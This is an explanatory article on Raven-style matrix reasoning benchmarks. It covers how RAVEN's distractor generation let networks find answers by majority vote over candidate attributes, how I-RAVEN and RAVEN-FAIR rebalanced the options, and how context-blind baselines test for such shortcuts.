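# Answer-set shortcuts in Raven-style matrix tests: scoring candidates together or one at a time

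## Matrix tests and the datasets built from them

A Raven-style matrix test is a visual puzzle. The solver sees a grid of figures with one missing, works out the rule that the others follow, and picks the missing figure from a set of options. Psychologists have used such tests to measure people's reasoning ability since the 1930s. Computer scientists have written programs to solve them since the 1960s, and since 2018 they have also generated millions of these puzzles to train and test neural networks. If the wrong options follow a pattern of their own, a solver can sometimes find the right answer by comparing the options without looking at the grid, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence of reasoning.

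### Raven's test

The psychologist John Raven developed the first version of his Progressive Matrices while studying with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trace its design to the practical needs of a study of the inherited and environmental causes of intellectual disability. Raven had to test parents and children at home, in schools and in noisy workplaces. Some could not read, and a full intelligence test took hours, so the items had to be wordless and nearly self-explanatory. The Standard Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, has 60 items in five sets, and they get harder within each set and from one set to the next. The easier items show a single picture with a piece cut out, or a 2×2 grid, and offer six options. The 3×3 grids offer eight.

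Raven had also studied with Charles Spearman, who held that one general factor underlies performance on all mental tests. Spearman called one component of this factor eductive ability, the ability to make sense of confusing material and find the pattern in it. Raven designed the matrices to test that component. On the practice item, the administrator tells the test-taker which option is correct but never explains why, because the test measures the ability to work out what kind of pattern is involved.

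### A matrix in numbers

Most datasets for machines use the 3×3 form, and numbers can replace the pictures. The matrix below comes from a language-model prompt in *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (3,5,5) | (6,5,5) | (4,5,5) |
| Second row | (4,3,1) | (3,3,1) | (6,3,1) |
| Third row | (6,1,7) | (4,1,7) | ? |

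Each triple gives a figure's shape, size and color, in that order. *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) gives this order for a rescaled copy of the same matrix. These properties are called attributes, meaning anything about a figure that a rule can govern. In the coding from *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Hu, Storks and colleagues, 2023), the shape number is the number of sides, so 3 is a triangle. The size number represents the diameter, and the color number represents the darkness of the shading.

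Taking one attribute at a time is easiest. Size is 5 all along the first row, 3 along the second, and 1 for the two figures in the third, so the missing figure has size 1. Color works the same way and gives 7. The shapes in the first row are 3, 6 and 4. The second row has the same three, shifted one place to the right, with the last wrapping round to the front. The third row already has 6 and 4, so the missing shape is 3. The answer is (3,1,7), a small triangle in shade 7.

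Someone who looked only at the third row would see the shape number drop from 6 to 4 and might well expect a 2, which is not a polygon. Only the two complete rows above rule out that reading.

The eight visible figures are the context panels. The figures to choose from are the candidates, or answer set. For this matrix they are (3,2,7), (7,1,5), (7,2,5), (7,2,7), (7,1,7), (3,1,7), (3,2,5) and (3,1,5). The sixth is correct and the other seven are distractors. Some distractors are nearly right. For example, (7,1,7) has the correct size and color but the wrong shape. A random guess is right one time in eight, so the chance level is 12.5%.

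Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that the test never defines what completing the matrix means, so an ingenious solver could find some reason for every option. In practice, the correct answer is the one with the simplest justification. The correct answer is clearer in a computer-generated matrix, because the program builds the matrix from a list of rules and the correct candidate is the one that follows them.

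### RAVEN

A few dozen hand-drawn items are too few to train a neural network, which usually needs thousands of examples, so researchers write programs that generate matrices. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, one of the two datasets that dominate this work. It has four rules.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | Size 5, 5, 5 |
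| Progression | The value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step | Shape 3, 4, 5 |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or the difference of the first two | Color 8, 2, 6 |
| Distribute three | The same three values appear in every row, shifted by one place | Shape 3, 6, 4, then 4, 3, 6, then 6, 4, 3 |

In the running example, two attributes follow the constant rule and one follows the distribute-three rule. A candidate must satisfy the rule for every attribute to be correct.

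Matrices in RAVEN come in seven layouts. The simplest puts a single object in the center of each panel, as in the example. Two others arrange objects in a 2×2 or a 3×3 grid, so the number and positions of the objects also become attributes. Two split the panel into halves, either left and right or top and bottom. The last two nest one object, or a 2×2 grid of them, inside a larger one. In the split and nested layouts, each part has its own rules, which increases the total number of rules in a problem. The survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) reports an average of 6.29 rules per problem. Objects may also be rotated, but the rotation is noise and no rule depends on it.

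The dataset has 70,000 problems: 42,000 for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing. A network learns from the training problems. Researchers use the validation problems to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and they report accuracy on the test problems, which the network has not seen.

In RAVEN's human benchmark, people got 84.4% of the problems right. Hu and colleagues reproduce the scores by layout, which range from 95.6% for a single central object down to 79.6% for the 3×3 grid. They note that the participants had some training on the task first, which matters for any comparison with Raven's own test.

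### PGM

Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had built the other main dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a year earlier. Their generator describes each matrix by up to four triples, each made of a relation, a kind of object (shape or line) and an attribute. For example, the triple "progression, shape, color" means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter in one direction across the grid. PGM's relations overlap only partly with RAVEN's. Both datasets have progression, and PGM's "consistent union" resembles RAVEN's distribute three. PGM also has the logical operations XOR, OR and AND. Applied to position, XOR puts a shape in the third panel wherever exactly one of the first two panels has one, OR wherever at least one does, and AND wherever both do.

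PGM problems have fewer rules than RAVEN problems, 1.37 on average by Małkiński and Mańdziuk's count. Part of their difficulty comes from attributes that no rule governs, which vary at random in many problems and which the solver has to ignore. Barrett and colleagues' best network scored 62.6% on test problems with this noise and 78.3% on those without it.

The dataset's distinguishing feature is its eight regimes, each of which separates the training problems from the test problems in a different way. Each regime has 1.42 million problems (1.2 million for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing), which makes more than eleven million in all. In the neutral regime, both sets draw on the same rules and values. In the interpolation regime, the network trains on every second value of size and color and is tested on the values in between. In the extrapolation regime, it trains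 on the lower half of the range and is tested on the upper half. The other five regimes keep particular combinations out of training. For instance, one omits every rule about the color of shapes, and another omits seven of the 29 possible triples. Unlike the neutral regime, these seven regimes test how networks handle unfamiliar material.

Barrett and colleagues deliberately gave PGM no human baseline. They thought a comparison would mislead, because people come to the test with no practice, while networks have trained on more than a million solved examples. Their informal trials suggest that practice matters a lot for people too, since very experienced participants could score above 80%, while people new to the format often could not answer every question.

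### How a network learns the task

The usual training method is the same for both datasets. The network receives the panels as images and produces one number for each candidate, its score. Call the scores s₁ to s₈. A function called softmax then turns them into eight probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₈))

The network's answer is the candidate with the highest probability. During training, the program also has the correct answer and uses it to compute a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct candidate. In the running example, the sixth candidate is correct, so the loss is −ln p₆.

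Suppose an untrained network gives all eight candidates the same score. Each then has probability 1/8, and the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. If training raises the correct candidate's score to 3 and leaves the others at 0, its probability rises to about 0.74 and the loss falls to about 0.30. Training makes this kind of change in many small steps. After each batch of problems, it adjusts the network's weights to raise the correct candidate's score and lower the distractors' scores, pushing hardest on the distractors that currently have the highest scores. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all eight leaves the probabilities unchanged.

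This calculation does not use the rules. The only feedback is which candidate was right, much as the person administering Raven's test points to the correct option without giving a reason. A network training on RAVEN gets this feedback on 42,000 problems, while a person taking the test gets it on a practice item or so.

Barrett and colleagues trained their network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each matrix as well as to choose an answer, and its accuracy in the neutral regime rose from 62.6% to 76.9%. This network chose the right candidate 87.4% of the time when it named the rules correctly and 34.8% of the time when it named them wrongly. That is consistent with the idea that its success depended on detecting the rules, though some matrices may be harder both to describe and to solve. The extra task has not become standard. Małkiński and Mańdziuk write that several groups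 found it lowered accuracy on RAVEN and its successors, but report overcoming this problem by encoding the rules differently.

### What the score is for, and how a shortcut spoils it

These datasets are meant to test whether a network can infer an abstract rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Some researchers object to reading that much into a matrix test, even when it works as intended. Yang and Kunda consider it a serious misuse to treat Raven's items as mere problems to solve and then make large claims about a machine's abilities, because the original test gives people a series of related, increasingly difficult items and measures how far they get. Barrett and colleagues concede that their networks were solving a very different problem from the one people face. But the narrower claim, that a network which picks the right candidate has worked out the rule, would still matter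 if it were true.

A correct answer shows that the test-taker found the rule only if there is no easier way to pick the right candidate. This worry is an old one in human testing. Barrett and colleagues note that too much preparation can invalidate an intelligence test, because test-takers learn tricks specific to it. They expect the danger to be greater with neural networks, which can memorize a great deal and are good at exploiting superficial regularities. Training does not favor the rule over the trick, because anything that raises the probability of the correct candidate lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the matrix.

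Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) mention that a network may learn to recognize pictures of animals by their blurry backgrounds, or cows by the landscape around them. They argue that shortcuts are more likely when a system can choose from a set of candidates than when it has to produce an answer itself. They also warn that generating problems automatically can introduce biases, some of them subtle. RAVEN and PGM both use automatically generated problems with a set of candidate answers.

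An answer-set shortcut is any way of finding the correct candidate by comparing the candidates with one another, without inferring the rule. Matrix tests are prone to such shortcuts because a program has to make seven wrong figures for every right one, and its method can leave a pattern that identifies the right one. Even a shortcut that only eliminates some of the distractors raises the score. If it eliminates four of the seven, a guess among the remaining four candidates is right 25% of the time, twice the chance level. If it eliminates six, a guess is right 50% of the time. A network that solves three problems in seven by inferring the rule and guesses among all eight candidates on the rest would also score 50%, so nobody could tell the two apart from the score alone.

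PGM's regimes change which rules and values appear in the test, but they don't protect against a shortcut that depends only on how the generator makes distractors. Such a shortcut could work just as well on a matrix with an unfamiliar rule, and a researcher might mistake the result for generalization. RAVEN's original method of making distractors did allow a shortcut of this kind.

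## How RAVEN's wrong answers point to the right one

RAVEN's generator makes every distractor from the correct answer, which it represents as a list of attribute values. It changes one attribute that a rule governs and leaves the rest alone. The new figure is wrong because it breaks that rule. The generator repeats this step until it has seven distractors. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, give two reasons for changing only one attribute. It greatly reduces the computation, and it makes the problem harder because the solver has to notice a small difference to tell a wrong candidate from the right one.

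Each wrong answer in RAVEN keeps the correct value of every attribute except one, so the correct values are the most common in the answer set. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2020), Hu, Ma and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing noticed that the correct answer is the candidate with the most common value of each attribute, so a solver can find it without looking at the matrix.

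### A vote on each attribute

The example below reuses the matrix from the previous section, whose answer is (3,1,7). The candidates listed there come from a repaired version of the dataset, but the ones below follow RAVEN's original method.

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Color | Attribute changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,7) | 3 | 1 | 7 | None (correct answer) |
| (4,1,7) | 4 | 1 | 7 | Shape |
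| (6,1,7) | 6 | 1 | 7 | Shape |
| (7,1,7) | 7 | 1 | 7 | Shape |
| (3,2,7) | 3 | 2 | 7 | Size |
| (3,4,7) | 3 | 4 | 7 | Size |
| (3,1,5) | 3 | 1 | 5 | Color |
| (3,1,2) | 3 | 1 | 2 | Color |
| Most common value | 3 (5 of 8) | 1 (6 of 8) | 7 (6 of 8) | |

Taking the most common value in each column gives (3,1,7), the correct answer. This calculation doesn't use the matrix's eight context panels.

Hu and colleagues print a real RAVEN problem with the same counts. Five of its eight candidates are black, six are pentagons and six share one size. Only the first candidate, the correct answer, belongs to all three groups. Every other candidate is missing from exactly one group, the one for the attribute that the generator changed.

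Voting on an attribute eliminates the same distractors as inferring its rule. In the example, a solver can find that the missing shape is 3 by inferring the shape rule or by counting how often each shape appears among the candidates. Both methods discard three distractors and leave five candidates. Settling the size as well leaves three, and settling the color leaves one. A network could therefore infer the easy rules, use counting in place of the hard ones, and get the same score as a network that inferred them all.

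The pattern is also easy to see in a diagram by Hu and colleagues, which has a dot for each candidate and a line between any two that differ in just one attribute. In the example, the correct answer has the most lines, one to each of the seven distractors. Each distractor with a changed shape has three lines, one to the answer and two to the others with a changed shape. The remaining distractors have two lines each. Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) inspected the generator's source code and, in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems*, draw only the seven changes that produced the distractors, which form a star with the answer in the middle.

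Neural networks can learn to use this pattern. Hu and colleagues trained one on the candidate answers alone, and it got more than 90% of RAVEN's problems right. Małkiński and Mańdziuk suggest that the shortcut may explain an early report of better-than-human performance on RAVEN.

### When the vote fails

If n of the seven distractors change an attribute, its correct value appears 8 − n times. In the example, n is 3 for shape and 2 for size and color, which gives the counts of 5, 6 and 6.

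The seven changes are divided among the attributes, so the majorities become clearer as the number of attributes rises. With three attributes, the correct value appears 5.7 times out of eight on average. A layout with one object in each half of the panel has six attributes, the shape, size and color of each object, and the correct value appears 6.8 times on average. Adding rules therefore makes a problem easier to solve by voting, even though solving it as intended takes more reasoning.

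Wrong values are unlikely to win the vote. Two distractors that change the same attribute must give it different values, or they would be the same figure. So if all eight candidates are different, each wrong value appears only once, and the correct value wins if it appears at least twice. The vote fails only when all seven distractors change the same attribute. The candidates then have eight different values for that attribute and agree on everything else, so counting is no better than guessing.

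The seven wrong answers should rarely all differ from the right one in the same attribute. Yang and colleagues list five shapes, six sizes and ten colors in RAVEN, so for a single central object only color has enough values for seven different changes. If the generator chose shape, size or color at random for each wrong answer, all seven would change color in one problem in 2,187 (3⁷). Such a problem would also be a poor test of reasoning, because a solver could answer it without using the shape and size rules.

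The vote is less reliable when distractors may differ from the answer in several attributes, because two distractors can then share a wrong value without being identical. If n distractors have a wrong value for an attribute, the correct value still appears 8 − n times, but a single wrong value may appear as many as n times. The correct value is therefore certain to win when n is 3 or less, but it may tie when n is 4 and lose when n is 5 or more. In the repaired answer set from the previous section, n is 4 for all three attributes, and the vote ties on each.

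### A different account of the flaw

In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) instead attributes the problem to distractors that often break several rules at once or have unbalanced attributes, so that the correct answer stands out as the one most similar to the rest. The imbalance and the similarity both fit the vote. But the claim that distractors often break several rules conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' description of their own method and with what Yang and colleagues found in the code. Camposampiero and colleagues, like Odouard and Mitchell, also trace the flaw to distractors with one altered attribute.

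Distractors that broke several rules would cause a different problem. If each of the seven broke two of the three rules in the example, none would satisfy more than one, so a solver could find any two rules and skip the third. The test would be easier, but the solver would still have to look at the matrix. With one change per distractor, a solver who looks at the matrix needs every rule that the distractors break, but it is possible to find the answer by counting, without knowing any of the rules.

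### Why near misses seemed a good choice

RAVEN took its approach from an earlier generator, which Wang and Su described in their 2015 paper *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*. They wanted to produce large numbers of problems like those in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version of the test for adults. To ensure that every problem had one clear answer, they set three conditions. The first is that the matrix must have at least one rule. The second, which they call correctness, is that exactly one candidate satisfies all the rules. The third, necessity, is that if the solver leaves out any rule, more than one candidate must fit the remaining rules.

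The distractors are near misses so that a solver needs every rule to find the answer. In the example, a solver who finds the size and color rules but misses the shape rule still has four candidates: (3,1,7), (4,1,7), (6,1,7) and (7,1,7). Missing only the size rule or only the color rule leaves three. If the distractors' attributes were all random, the correct answer might be the only candidate of size 1. The size rule alone would then be enough, and the problem would no longer test whether the solver can find and combine three rules.

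A program could meet the necessity condition by making candidates that fit each incomplete set of rules, but this is slow. Three rules have seven incomplete sets, counting the empty one, and seven rules have 127. Wang and Su avoid most of this work with a property they call monotonicity: a candidate that satisfies a set of rules also satisfies any smaller set drawn from it. The program therefore needs to consider only the sets that leave out one rule, which means three sets for three rules and seven sets for seven rules.

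For each of these sets, the program breaks the missing rule and keeps the others, which means changing one attribute of the correct answer. It also spreads the distractors across the rules. With three rules, it makes three distractors for each and then discards two of the nine at random. This can produce the split in the example, where three distractors change shape, two change size and two change color.

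Wang and Su tested their problems on 24 volunteers, who also took items from Raven's Advanced test. Error rates on the two sets were similar for problems with one, two and three rules. This is good evidence that the generated problems were about as hard as Raven's, but it does not show how the volunteers found their answers. The comparison was also unlikely to expose the flaw, because many items in the Advanced test have it too. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, describe a strategy called counting, in which the test-taker picks the option whose elements recur most often among the other options.

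All three conditions concern a solver who is looking for rules. They constrain how the candidates relate to the matrix but not to one another, so an answer set can meet all three and still reveal which candidate is correct.

Zhang and colleagues checked the problems with a program that was given the attribute values and the possible rules, and chose the candidate that satisfied the most rules. In the example, the correct answer satisfies three and each distractor satisfies two. The program solved every problem, which they took as confirmation that only one candidate satisfies all the rules. Because the program always used the rules, this check also could not reveal that a solver might succeed without them.

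### How many near misses a problem needs

The flaw in RAVEN is that all seven distractors are near misses of the correct answer, which puts the answer at the center of the set. The necessity condition does require near misses, but only one for each rule. For the matrix in the example, (7,1,7), (3,2,7) and (3,1,5) would be enough, and these are the only near misses in the repaired answer set. Its other four distractors each differ from the answer in two or three attributes, which evens out the counts.

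Problems with more rules leave less room for this. Suppose a problem has k rules, each governing a different attribute, and the answer set includes one near miss for each rule. For any one of these attributes, the correct answer and the near misses for the other k − 1 rules all have the correct value. The correct value therefore appears at least k times among the eight candidates, and no wrong value can appear more than 8 − k times. With five or more rules, the correct value must win the vote on every attribute, whatever the remaining distractors look like.

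RAVEN has many problems of this kind. When each half of the panel holds one object, a distractor can break any of six rules, so an answer set that tests them all needs at least six near misses. The correct value of each attribute then appears at least six times. Yang and colleagues describe a related difficulty for test designers, which is that most distractors have to share features with the correct answer. Otherwise they would look out of place beside the matrix, and solvers could dismiss them at a glance. With only eight candidates, a designer who wants to keep the vote from revealing the answer in these problems has to let the solver ignore some of the rules.

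## Rebuilding the options: I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR

Only RAVEN's distractors needed replacing, because its matrices were sound. Hu and colleagues released Impartial-RAVEN (I-RAVEN), and Benny, Pekar and Wolf independently released RAVEN-FAIR in 2021. Both datasets keep the original matrices and correct answers, but each uses a different method to create the seven wrong answers.

### Three splits

Hu and colleagues call their method the attribute bisection tree. The program starts with the correct answer, picks three of its attributes, and picks one new value for each. For each attribute in turn, it copies every candidate it has so far and gives the copies that attribute's new value, so the set grows from one candidate to two, then four, then eight.

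In the running example, the correct answer is (3,1,7), and the new values are 7 for shape, 2 for size and 5 for color. The order of the steps does not affect the finished set.

| Step | Change to the copies | Candidates added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (3,1,7) |
| 1 | Shape becomes 7 | (7,1,7) |
| 2 | Size becomes 2 | (3,2,7), (7,2,7) |
| 3 | Color becomes 5 | (3,1,5), (7,1,5), (3,2,5), (7,2,5) |

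Camposampiero and colleagues print these eight candidates, in shuffled order, for this matrix. They include every combination of shape 3 or 7, size 1 or 2, and color 7 or 5. Each value therefore appears four times, so a vote ties on every attribute.

The tie depends on all the copies in a step getting the same new value. If the program drew a color separately for each of the four copies in the last step, color 7 would still appear four times, but each wrong color might appear only once. The correct color would then win the vote again.

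More elaborate comparisons fail too. If the correct answer to some other matrix were (7,2,5) and the program picked 3, 1 and 7 as the new values, it would produce the same eight candidates. It could also produce them by starting from any other candidate in the set. If the program is equally likely to start from any of the eight, no comparison within the set can identify the correct answer.

I-RAVEN's eight candidates are like the corners of a cube, where each edge joins two candidates that differ in just one attribute. Every candidate therefore differs from three others in just one attribute. In RAVEN, by contrast, each of the seven distractors differs from the correct answer in just one attribute, which makes the answer easy to pick out.

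Hu and colleagues also removed a visual clue by giving all of I-RAVEN's distractors the same uniformity as the correct answer. Uniformity is a noise attribute that controls whether the objects in a panel look alike, in layouts with several objects. No rule depends on it, but a distractor with the wrong uniformity might look out of place beside the matrix.

### The price is fewer near misses

A balanced set has to contain some distractors that are further from the correct answer.

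| Attributes that differ from the correct answer | Distractors in RAVEN | Distractors in I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 3 |
| Two | 0 | 3 |
| Three | 0 | 1 |

The set still has one near miss for each rule, so a solver must know all three rules to be certain of the answer. But a solver who knows only some of the rules can eliminate more candidates than before. The next table compares I-RAVEN's set with the RAVEN-style set from the previous section, for a solver who does not count votes.

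| Rules the solver has found | Candidates left, RAVEN-style | Candidates left, I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 5 | 4 |
| Size | 6 | 4 |
| Color | 6 | 4 |
| Shape and size | 3 | 2 |
| Shape and color | 3 | 2 |
| Size and color | 4 | 2 |

A solver that has found two of the three rules and guesses from there is right half the time on I-RAVEN and about 31% of the time, on average, on the RAVEN-style set. A network that always found two rules and never the third would score 50% on I-RAVEN problems like this one without fully solving any of them.

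Near misses still appeal to designers for this reason. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) presents ten visual reasoning tasks, including mazes, with four distractors each. Every distractor is the correct solution with exactly one violation, such as a path that goes through a wall. The stated aims are to make the distractors plausible and to show what kind of mistake a model tends to make. But RAVEN's distractors were also made by altering the correct answer. If the four violations fall in different parts of the picture, then wherever the options differ, four of the five agree, and a solver could find the correct one by choosing the option that always matches the majority.

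Near misses aren't necessary for diagnosing errors, either. I-RAVEN's set has a candidate for every combination of right and wrong values on its three attributes. Someone who chooses (7,2,7) has probably worked out the color but neither the shape nor the size. A set made only of near misses has no option with both of these errors.

### Problems with more than three rules

Many RAVEN problems have more than three rules, but the attribute bisection tree changes only three attributes. When each half of the panel holds one object, there are six rules, and all eight candidates share the correct values for three of the six attributes. A solver can identify those three attributes from the candidates alone and ignore their rules.

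A better program could not avoid this with eight candidates. The previous section showed that near misses for five or more rules make every vote favor the correct answer, and even four rules are too many for a tie on every attribute. On each attribute, the correct answer and the near misses for the other three rules all have the correct value, which gives it four appearances. The vote ties only if the remaining three distractors all share the fourth near miss's wrong value. A tie on all four attributes would therefore make those three distractors identical, so at least one attribute must favor the correct answer. With eight candidates, three is the most rules that can each have a near miss while every vote still ties.

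Yang and Kunda describe an earlier use of the same arrangement of options in IMak, a program that the psychologists Blum and Holling released in 2018 to generate matrix problems for people. For a problem with three rules, IMak also takes two values of each attribute and offers all eight combinations. With four rules there are sixteen combinations, and IMak discards half of them. If it discarded every combination with an odd number of wrong values, the vote would still tie on all four attributes. But every distractor would then have at least two wrong values, so any three rules would be enough to find the answer.

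### Are the new options easier?

Removing near misses should help a solver that makes small mistakes, and there is good evidence that it does. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec (2023), in *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition*, trained nine versions of a network that does not learn from distractors. The network predicts the properties of the missing figure from the eight context panels. It then estimates the properties of each candidate, and a fixed formula picks the one closest to the prediction.

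They trained all nine versions on RAVEN and tested them on both datasets. Both datasets have the same matrices and correct answers, so each version makes the same predictions on both, and only the distractors can change its score. Seven of the nine versions scored higher on I-RAVEN. One of the weaker ones rose from 17.8% to 45.4%, and a fairly strong one from 82.8% to 88.5%. The two best fell slightly, from 97.0% to 95.4% and from 96.3% to 94.9%. All nine improved under a stricter measure, which compares definite values instead of probabilities and counts a tie for closest as a failure.

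The running example shows why. Suppose a network predicts the right size and color but the wrong shape, and is equally likely to predict any of the four wrong shapes, 4 to 7. The RAVEN-style set contains (4,1,7), (6,1,7) and (7,1,7), so the network picks a wrong candidate whenever it predicts shape 4, 6 or 7. If it predicts shape 5, four candidates, including the correct one, tie for closest, so its overall chance of being right is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%. I-RAVEN's set has an exact match only for shape 7. For the other three predictions, the correct answer ties with (7,1,7), which gives an overall chance of 3/4 × 1/2, or about 38%.

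A network that does train on distractors may not benefit in the same way. Hu and colleagues' own network scored 60.8% on I-RAVEN and 60.7% on RAVEN, and they attribute the similar scores to its reliance on the rules in the matrix. Training on near misses may also have taught it to make finer distinctions, which offset the harder options. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's comparison is a better test of the options themselves, because each trained network is identical in the two conditions.

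In I-RAVEN, a small error can still lead to the wrong choice. Li trained a language model on text descriptions of the problems, leaving out every problem with a progression rule, and then tested it on that rule. In the layout with one central object, the model produced 96.88% of the tokens (the units of text in its answer) correctly but chose the right candidate only 45.31% of the time. Li attributes this to the options often differing by only one or two tokens. That fits the distance count, since six of the seven distractors differ from the answer in one or two attributes. The model chose correctly between 44% and 50% of the time in all seven layouts. A solver who worked out two of the three varying attributes and guessed the third would score about the same, although other mixtures of errors could also produce these figures.

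### RAVEN-FAIR's random tree

RAVEN-FAIR's method is looser. As Yang and Kunda describe it, the program starts with only the correct answer in the set, then repeatedly picks a random candidate from the set and adds a copy with one attribute changed at random, until there are eight candidates. A distractor may therefore be a copy of the correct answer with one change, or a copy of another distractor with a further change. This method could produce the set below for the running example.

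| Candidate | Made from | Attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1,7) | Correct answer | None |
| (3,4,7) | (3,1,7) | Size |
| (6,1,7) | (3,1,7) | Shape |
| (3,4,2) | (3,4,7) | Color |
| (6,1,5) | (6,1,7) | Color |
| (5,4,7) | (3,4,7) | Shape |
| (6,3,7) | (6,1,7) | Size |
| (5,4,1) | (5,4,7) | Color |

Here the vote gives the wrong answer. Size 4 appears four times and size 1 three times, color 7 has a clear majority, and shapes 3 and 6 tie, so the only candidate that fits is (3,4,7), a distractor. The set also has no near miss for color, so a solver with the shape and size rules can find (3,1,7) without the color rule. The attribute bisection tree guarantees a near miss for each attribute it changes, but this method produces one only by chance.

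Lines drawn from each candidate to the ones made from it form a branching tree. The correct answer tends to be near the middle because it was there first and has had the most opportunities to gain branches. Yang and Kunda in one review, and Yang and colleagues in another, argue that this makes RAVEN-FAIR sound for a single problem but not as a dataset. A solver who sees thousands of problems with their answers could learn to favor the middle of the tree, while someone who sees only one problem has no reason to.

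Suppose a solver can see the whole tree and always picks its center, the candidate whose removal leaves no connected group of more than four. For k from 4 to 7, the probability that one branch growing from the correct answer holds exactly k distractors is 1/k. These probabilities add up to 0.76, which leaves a probability of 0.24 that the correct answer is the only center. With probability 0.25, the largest branch holds exactly four distractors, as in the example, and the correct answer ties with one of them. If the solver guesses between the two, its overall chance of picking the correct answer is 0.24 + 0.125, or about 37%, nearly three times the chance level.

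The tree is harder to identify in practice because two distractors made by giving the same figure different sizes also differ from each other in only one attribute. Comparing candidates therefore suggests links that are not in the tree. Yang and Kunda report that networks trained on the candidates alone scored below 20% on both repaired versions, compared with 70% to more than 90% on RAVEN.

Yang and Kunda consider a score slightly above chance reasonable when the matrix is hidden, as a tradeoff for plausible distractors, and they leave the balance to the designer's judgment. I-RAVEN shows that this tradeoff is unnecessary when only three attributes vary. Six of its seven distractors share at least one of those attributes with the correct answer, yet the answer is no more typical of the set than any other candidate. Yang and Kunda's point is stronger for problems with four or more rules.

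*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) recommends I-RAVEN for testing reasoning models, and Camposampiero and colleagues use its attribute bisection tree to make the options for I-RAVEN-X. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2025) bases ten tests of generalization on I-RAVEN. In one of them, color stays constant along the rows in every training problem but follows some other rule in every test problem. If the options were unbalanced, a vote on the candidates would work under either rule, so this kind of test needs balanced options.

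### What balancing leaves in place

The argument that I-RAVEN's answer set reveals nothing assumed that the program was equally likely to start from any of the eight candidates. That assumption fails if some values are correct more often than others across the dataset. Suppose color 7 were correct twice as often as color 5, and the program chose wrong colors evenly. When both colors appeared among the candidates, a solver who saw only the candidates could choose 7 and be right two times in three. If all three attributes were equally unbalanced, the solver would find the correct answer 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time, even though every vote ties.

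The rules themselves can create such preferences. When the third value in a row is the sum of the first two, it tends to be large. Camposampiero and colleagues describe how their program draws values for I-RAVEN-X, and for a 3×3 matrix with values from 0 to 9, this procedure makes 9 the correct value in about 29% of addition problems and 0 in only 1%. Subtraction favors small values, and progressions favor the middle of the range. These effects largely cancel out for a solver who cannot see the matrix, because that solver doesn't know which rule applies. If the four rules are equally common, and addition is as common as subtraction, each value is correct between 9% and 11% of the time.

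That is too even to be much use. Any such preference in I-RAVEN is probably weak too, because a network trained on the candidates alone could learn it, and the two networks Hu and colleagues trained this way scored 12.2% and 14.2%.

Balancing the candidates against one another also doesn't stop a solver from eliminating some of them by a crude comparison with the matrix. In the running example, no context panel has shape 7 or size 2. A solver who rejects every candidate with an unfamiliar value is left with (3,1,7) and (3,1,5), and has a 50% chance of guessing right without inferring a rule. This works because the constant and distribute-three rules always repeat a value that is already in the matrix, while a randomly chosen wrong value may be new. If a program took its wrong values from the matrix instead, the correct value could stand out under the progression and arithmetic rules, because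 it may be the only one that doesn't appear in the matrix.

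## Checking an answer set with the matrix hidden

If the candidates reveal nothing about the answer, a solver who can't see the matrix should do no better than chance. Researchers test this with a context-blind model, a network trained and tested on the candidates alone. Barrett and colleagues ran this check on PGM in 2018, and Hu and colleagues later ran it on RAVEN. Other researchers run a similar check on language models by withholding the question.

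### Training without the matrix

The researcher removes the eight context panels from the input of an ordinary matrix-solving network, leaving only the eight candidates. The researcher then trains the network as usual, tests it on new problems because it may have memorized the training problems, and compares its accuracy with chance (12.5%).

Removing the matrix hardly changes the network's size, so a low score with the matrix hidden is not the result of a smaller network. Małkiński and Mańdziuk count 11,499,430 adjustable weights in one version of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, and 11,474,342 in the same version without the matrix.

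The network has to both train and take the test without the matrix. If it trained on all sixteen panels and was then tested with blanks in place of the matrix, the input would be unlike anything in its training, and it might score badly even if the candidates gave the answer away. A high score would also have a different meaning, because it would show that the network had been making little use of the matrix all along.

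### What blind networks score

The PGM score below comes from Barrett and colleagues, and the others from Małkiński and Mańdziuk. CoPINet is a network designed to contrast the candidates with one another.

| Dataset | Blind network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | CoPINet | 94.2% |
| RAVEN | ResNet | 71.9% |
| PGM, neutral regime | ResNet | 22.4% |
| RAVEN-FAIR | ResNet | 17.2% |
| I-RAVEN | CoPINet | 14.2% |
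| I-RAVEN | ResNet | 12.2% |

If a network scores well above chance on new problems with the matrix hidden, this proves that the candidates alone carry information about which one is correct, but not what that information is. The network might compare the candidates, favor attribute values that are correct unusually often, or favor places in the list where the correct answer appears more often. Shuffling the candidates would rule out the last possibility, and showing the network only one candidate at a time would rule out comparison.

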